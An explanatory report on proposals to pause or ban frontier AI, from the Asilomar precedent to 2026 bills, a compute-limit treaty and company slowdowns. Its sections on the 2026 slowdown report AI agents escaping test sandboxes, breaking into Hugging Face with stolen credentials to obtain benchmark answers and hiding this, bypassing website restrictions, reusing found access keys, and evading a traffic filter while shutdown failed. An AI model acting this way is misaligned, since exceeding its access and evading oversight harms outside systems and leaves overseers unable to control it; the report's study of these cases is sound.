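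Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the risk was small. The outcome alone doesn't settle this, since precautions against an unlikely catastrophe can be sensible even if it never comes. Grace is unsure whether the scientists involved would have stopped for longer if the risk had looked worse, because they badly wanted to continue their research and avoid outside regulation. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, thought that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

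Critics object to who took part in the Asilomar meeting and what they discussed. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, complained that the meeting considered only experiments that the participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. The historian Susan Wright calls the meeting "inherently political" in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications because the meeting was meant to support an existing decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls. Leaving out biological weapons was a serious omission. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to develop them, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved.

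Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Asilomar model lets a technology's developers shape both its regulation and public opinion about it. In an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scholar Ben Hurlbut concludes that scientific self-regulation has in the long run "engendered reactive distrust".

Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, believed that the 1975 meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting gives their view some support. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, gathered at Asilomar to discuss subjects that ranged from biological weapons to the ownership of genetic resources. They produced 27 statements, each of which needed the backing of only about a tenth of the participants,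 and no single conclusion. But nobody's experiments were on hold until the meeting reached a result, so there was less pressure to agree than in 1975.

Cambridge is better evidence on whether the public can take part. A board made up mostly of people without scientific training studied the question for a few months, added some precautions and let the research continue. The critics are right that Asilomar left out people with a stake in the result, and the scientists seem to have been too afraid of what such people would decide.

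### What a moratorium on AI would lack

Few organisations can develop frontier AI, as few could work with recombinant DNA, which helps efforts to control it. But the AI developers are rival companies in several countries, with private investors and no common funder that could make safety a condition of support. Commercial interest in recombinant DNA arrived mostly after the rules. A follow-up conference in 2000 concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited even biotechnology, in part because commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. Cobb thinks that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and that it is too late to do this for AI.

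It would also be hard to make such a narrow request of AI companies. Berg's committee asked biologists to put off a few experiments, whereas training more capable models is the main business of the companies that would have to stop. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause about as long as the biologists', but it would have halted all training of systems more powerful than the best then available.

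AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium. Biologists gave up little by using a strain that dies outside the laboratory, because it can still copy a gene in the laboratory. An AI model's ability to write software or plan a long project makes it useful but could also make it dangerous, and weakening the model removes both the usefulness and the danger. Developers can instead restrict what a capable model has access to. This is closer to physical containment, but the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests show that it can fail.

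Rowe and Martin could learn from their mouse experiments because bacteria do not behave differently in an experiment. Some AI models do, so a moratorium that waited for similar evidence about AI could last a long time.

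## Proposals to ban frontier AI development by law or treaty

In March 2023, campaigners asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. By the autumn of 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills that would indefinitely ban the most advanced AI and imprison people who built it. The bills target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but they would also restrict some of the AI that companies are building now.

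### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, published the pause letter of March 2023 shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his own AI company that July.

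The letter's signatories called for a pause of at least six months but did not specify what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then.

The institute's statement of October 2025 calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which describes a treaty that could put such a ban into practice. The public support condition goes beyond affirmative safety, because superintelligence would stay illegal if scientists agreed that it was safe but most people didn't want it.

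By September 2026 the institute was asking for both licensing and a limited ban. In *Statement*, its head, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI companies and require them to guarantee that their systems were safe before development and again before release. He wanted an outright halt only for the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable ones that then do the same. That week 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

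### The American and British bills

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

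In the same month, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill written by the campaign group ControlAI. The table compares the American bill with ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The details of the American bill come from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

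| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
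| Other restrictions | A ban on systems with any "precursor" trait, such as being able to deceive people or help design weapons of mass destruction | A ban on automating AI research; precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison; for companies, the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
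| Exit condition for the ban | None | None |

The American bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it. The moratorium would therefore give way to safety requirements once there were rules and a regulator, even if no one had learned how to make AI safe. A president could end the pause quickly by having the department write weak rules, or prolong it for years by delaying them.

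The British draft covers recklessness as well as intent. If someone's work had materially improved an AI system's ability to hack, for example, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person had unreasonably ignored the risk or gone ahead despite it. Good intentions and voluntary safety commitments would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. Courts would normally order the model to be destroyed.

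Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would affect one of the leading developers. The draft covers any project that does a substantial part of its technical or organisational work in the United Kingdom. A company could not avoid the ban just by renting computers abroad, but it could avoid it by moving the whole project. Partly for that reason, the draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold ministerial meetings about it at least twice a year.

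Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the American bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried about the same risks, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress.

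In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Ministers prefer narrower powers. In October they proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

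### A draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian non-profit that spent two decades on the technical problem of making AI safe before shifting its focus towards policy in 2023.

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China, because a halt by one country would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest. The agreement therefore has to cover every country that could build frontier AI.

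It divides training runs into three groups:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors check that it uses only approved methods.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.

The upper limit would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will make future models trained at that limit more capable than today's.

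To enforce the limit, the members would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so running all 16 at full speed for a week gives

16 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 10²² FLOP.

A run on a legal, unmonitored cluster could thus reach the approval threshold in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the threshold for the outright ban. Inspectors could miss a few small clusters without much harm, but not a large number working together.

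#### Restrictions on research

A limit on compute would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP would, after a little over four years, match one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. In less than six years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4, which took 500 times as much. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

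The agreement therefore prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They describe restricting research as "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the compute limit effective.

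Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce. Researchers can work on an idea without a large building or much electricity, and AI can now do some of the work for them. Reason cites an estimate by METR, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once developers had trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In November 2025, they thought their plan would work if countries adopted it at once. A year later, an agreement that left the use of existing models unrestricted might no longer stop progress.

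#### Countries outside, and the end of the agreement

Countries that joined would get help with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with any other means they had to disrupt the work.

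An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want rule changes to need the agreement of only a small number of states so that the council can act quickly. Most countries would have to accept limits they had little part in setting.

The conditions for ending the restrictions are still only suggestions. They include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project for further development. The ban might therefore lead to an international project rather than renewed competition between companies.

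Because members would keep their chips, a country that broke with the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before anybody could stop it. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the time needed to build it to a decade or more. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they hope that inspections and the threat of enforcement would deter anyone from trying to build superintelligence.

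### Building an off switch before using it

Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), had described the strategy behind the agreement six months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In the one they favour, countries first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means for stopping frontier AI development. The countries later use it to begin a "Halt", a global moratorium that lasts until there is "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". Barnett and Scher warn that reaching this confidence might take decades.

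The other three scenarios are an American government project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
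| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt, and apply to a halt that countries have managed to put in place. They list "difficult to implement" separately among its disadvantages. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the table's other scenarios, after years in which the participants had come to distrust one another.

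An off switch, which would let governments halt development later, is easier to defend than an immediate halt because even people who think the risk is low today may still want that option. It also requires less agreement about when development could resume, since development would not yet have stopped. But building it would mean tracking chips and admitting inspectors, which would be expensive and intrusive even if governments never used it.

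### Why stop everyone

Advocates of a ban think the possible harm is so large that even a modest probability of it justifies stopping. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that societies take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents. The 10% is an expert guess, for which they cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most evidently thought it was lower. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 1% chance would be far above what regulators accept from reactors.

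A ban also has a practical advantage over safety requirements, because regulators would not have to judge safety cases for highly capable models, which Westover argues nobody knows how to do. It would also relieve companies of the fear that rivals would continue development while they paused, which led Anthropic to withdraw its promise.

The other main reason advocates give for a ban is that, faced with the evidence dilemma, they would rather act too early than too late. Giving up some systems that would have been safe is a drawback of this policy.

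A halt would also give governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that people who don't believe in the risk of losing control of AI might support a ban for these reasons. But such people would presumably want a shorter or looser ban.

### What a ban would cost

More capable AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a ban would postpone these benefits. Advocates reply that existing models and specialised tools would remain available, but some of the benefits may depend on the general abilities the ban is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept this and count the lost benefits as a drawback of their plan.

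Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on its length, as an example with invented numbers shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay leads to 20 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A ten-year ban would then lead to 200 million deaths, and would save more lives than that if it reduced the risk by over 2.5 percentage points. A forty-year ban would have to reduce the risk by more than 10 points, which is impossible if the risk without a ban was only 10%.

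People who also count future generations will accept a much longer ban, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. People who doubt that AI would save 20 million lives a year will also accept a longer ban. But a ban that other countries evade could delay AI's benefits just as much and reduce the risk very little.

### A rush when the ban ends

Another objection to a ban is that chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody could use them for large training runs, and that developers would use them all at once when the ban ended. This accumulation is known as an overhang.

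Suppose that during a five-year ban the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three every year. When the ban ends, developers have 2⁵ = 32 times as many chips, and each does the work of 3⁵ = 243, so their effective compute is almost 8,000 times greater. They might then go from a familiar model to a far more capable one in a single step, whereas without the ban they would have made the same increase over five years and could have learned from the failures of the models in between.

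By the same arithmetic, a six-month pause would produce a jump of only about 2.4-fold, so the objection was not a strong reason to reject the 2023 letter. The objection matters much more for long bans, which are also the ones that might leave enough time to solve the safety problems.

Restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove most of the jump if it worked, leaving the 32-fold increase from chips. That figure is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models with them. Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If they tripled it every six months and tested the new models each time, even the 8,000-fold increase would take about four years.

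The gradual exit that advocates propose is a good answer for a ban that ends as planned, but it requires the members to stay in the agreement until the end. If the agreement collapses because two powers suspect each other of cheating, both will have a stock of chips and a strong reason to hurry, and advocates have a poor answer for that case.

### Banning something nobody can define

Superintelligence does not exist, so lawmakers have to define it by what it might be able to do. Its opponents have not settled on a definition. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* counted a system as superintelligent only if it could compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The group's later bill drops the reference to international stability.

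The American definition sets a lower bar than the name suggests, since it includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The list of precursor traits is broader still. Reason objects that the first trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, already applies to models in use. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is also a listed trait. If that description is accurate, even possessing such a model would be illegal.

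Sanders and Casar could answer that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so it must cover the systems that lead to it. That is a reasonable argument for banning some current AI, but supporters should then defend the bill as a ban on current AI. Many people who want to ban a hypothetical superintelligence may not want to ban the model they use at work. Vague terms are also a particular problem in criminal law because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison.

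Scher and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by setting a limit on training compute. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a limit on it would make clear what was illegal. But their restrictions on research bring the problem back, because somebody would have to decide whether a paper about making medical software more efficient also showed how to make general-purpose AI more capable.

### Force against countries that refuse

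A worldwide ban needs a way to deal with a government that refuses to stop development. Scher and colleagues write of disrupting dangerous development without specifying how, though the methods presumably include sabotage and military attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was more explicit in a 2023 Time magazine article, where he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

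Critics fear that this would cause the kind of catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. Advocates answer that the alternatives are also dangerous, since a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from superintelligence might attack first. They also expect that few countries would openly challenge an agreement backed by both the United States and China, because most depend on one or both of them for trade or security.

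That is plausible for a small country with one large data centre. It is much less plausible if the country that refuses to join, or later leaves, has nuclear weapons. Threatening to bomb its data centres would be either unconvincing or extremely dangerous, so the ban would have to rely on sanctions and denying it chips. The risk of war under a ban therefore depends mostly on which countries agree to it, and Barnett and Scher's "low" rating seems right only if all the nuclear powers with serious AI programmes take part.

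### Temporary bans that never end

The biologists of 1974 knew they would meet early the next year to reconsider their moratorium. Supporters of an AI ban cannot name such a date, and their conditions for lifting it are hard to satisfy. Experts disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control, so "broad scientific consensus" may never come. Whether there is "justified confidence" depends on who has to be confident. Some of the evidence needed may also be impossible to get without building the systems the ban forbids.

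A ban could also remain in place for political reasons after it was no longer justified. Officials would be blamed for lifting it too early, but hardly anyone would blame them for cures that went undiscovered because they kept it. If lifting the ban required the consent of both the United States and China, either could refuse because it feared falling behind afterwards. The agency that tracked chips and questioned researchers would have an interest in its own survival, and a government could use the same powers against its opponents.

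Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit the monitoring powers narrowly and have several countries share control of them. These precautions are sensible, but Scher and colleagues are comparing their proposal with almost unregulated development. Somebody who worries about authoritarian government could instead prefer licensing, which requires less surveillance of researchers.

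They also argue that planning for a long halt keeps a short one possible, while the reverse may not be true. Governments could make the possibility of a short halt more believable by requiring a fresh vote every few years, but an early vote could end the ban before anyone had solved the safety problems. ControlAI's draft has a weaker form of review, which covers emergency directions (orders that a minister can give when an AI system becomes dangerous) but not the ban itself. These directions expire after six months at most unless the minister reviews the evidence and explains the renewal to Parliament.

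## The slowdown that AI companies began in 2026

A company can slow down whenever it likes, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. Between June and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for ways to slow the whole industry and took some steps on their own. This is the closest AI has come to the biologists' moratorium of 1974, although the AI companies mostly kept going while they asked for rules, instead of stopping until rules were worked out as the biologists did.

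### A request for brakes

In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. According to Quartz, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Clark told CNN that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

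Clark and Favaro thought that stopping alone would only change who led the field, and they did not offer to do so. In their view, a credible slowdown requires several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each must also be able to check that the others have stopped. They admitted that this would be difficult, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that cheated could take the lead. Nothing that AI companies did in the following six months met these requirements.

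In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They warned that automated research might speed up AI progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

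The signatories asked for tools that would make a pause possible later, with a neutral party to verify it, but they did not promise to stop anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

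### Agents that attacked outside systems

The statement appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Nolan, the models broke out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get the answers to the benchmark. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI realised its own test had caused it.

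OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the attack might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not say whether it agreed.

More cases came out over the next two months, including the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) lists several others. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed the restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Other agents used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The known damage was small, and OpenAI found no sign that medical records had leaked from the Australian site.

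### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

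Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if researchers used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

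1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives a team of outsiders roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
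3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Anthropic committed itself to the first step unilaterally, and METR's evaluators were at work there by October. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The evaluators are supposed to make a slowdown verifiable, but without that evidence, a rival that doubts Anthropic would have to trust METR.

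### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI went further than Anthropic, but only after another escape. On 20 September, one of its research models was working on a question in a training environment that should have kept it offline. The model found a gap in the internet traffic filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it.

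OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after checking that its fixes worked and doing more adversarial testing. It planned to start a new training run with better alignment rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

Within days, news came that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's researchers had found risks serious enough to stop the launch, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), and Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

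OpenAI briefly applied something like affirmative safety to itself. It stopped its most important work, set conditions for restarting, and decided for itself when it had met them. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", in an essay quoted by The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

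### The antitrust obstacle

On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. They argue that rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

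The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the other two as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

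The plaintiffs don't dispute that the safety concerns are real. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their legal theory may fail, but while it is untested, the legally safest course for a company is to slow down alone, which the companies say they cannot do for long.

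An exemption looked unlikely that autumn. Senator Hawley, who wants much stricter AI regulation, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but his administration had been willing to hold up individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government acted with few published rules, so companies could not plan a joint slowdown around its interventions.

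### What Anthropic did in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can add to, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

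The speed limit is the newest idea. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without necessarily stopping it.

Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put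 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That fairly describes how much ground Anthropic might lose to its competitors, but how much time the delay gives everyone else is a separate question.

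### Why six weeks may be worth only three days

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over AI research. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of each measure. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods do much better:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
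|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait of 14 days achieves more than a delay of six weeks because the six-week delay holds up only a single training run while research continues. Anthropic's staff and their AI assistants will keep finding better methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one that would have started in November, making up for most of the lost time.

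A waiting period for each new model slows research a little, because the company has to use an older model in the meantime. The next model therefore arrives later, and then has its own waiting period. These delays accumulate, so the second milestone is delayed by more than the first.

The estimates for waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the acceleration, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All of the figures are also medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of something that has never happened.

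Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with superintelligence as the milestone. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back.

A simpler calculation shows how much that matters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of Claude before people lose the ability to stop it, and that no progress at all happens during each wait. The total delay would then be

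6 × 14 = 84 days.

Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that because in their version research continues during the wait. Both waiting periods are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### Capping the compute for research

Lifland would like a longer wait. He also sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the compute that companies may use for AI research. Automated research needs compute both to run the AI systems that design and program the experiments and to run the experiments themselves. A cap restricts both uses, however good those AI systems become. Under a waiting period, a company can still use all its research chips for work with last quarter's model.

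If research were capped, companies could still use their chips to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would cause a year's delay, about six times the delay Lifland expects from a 60–90 day wait, although the two estimates measure slightly different things.

The cap would be harder to police. Inspectors would need to know how a company was using its chips, and somebody would have to decide whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable counts as safety research or capabilities research. Companies would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see the work, but they would need more freedom to report than METR had in November.

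### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for directly limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

That requires a way to measure capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better. Engineers usually give the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open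 mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Unlike training compute, loss also reflects better algorithms. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

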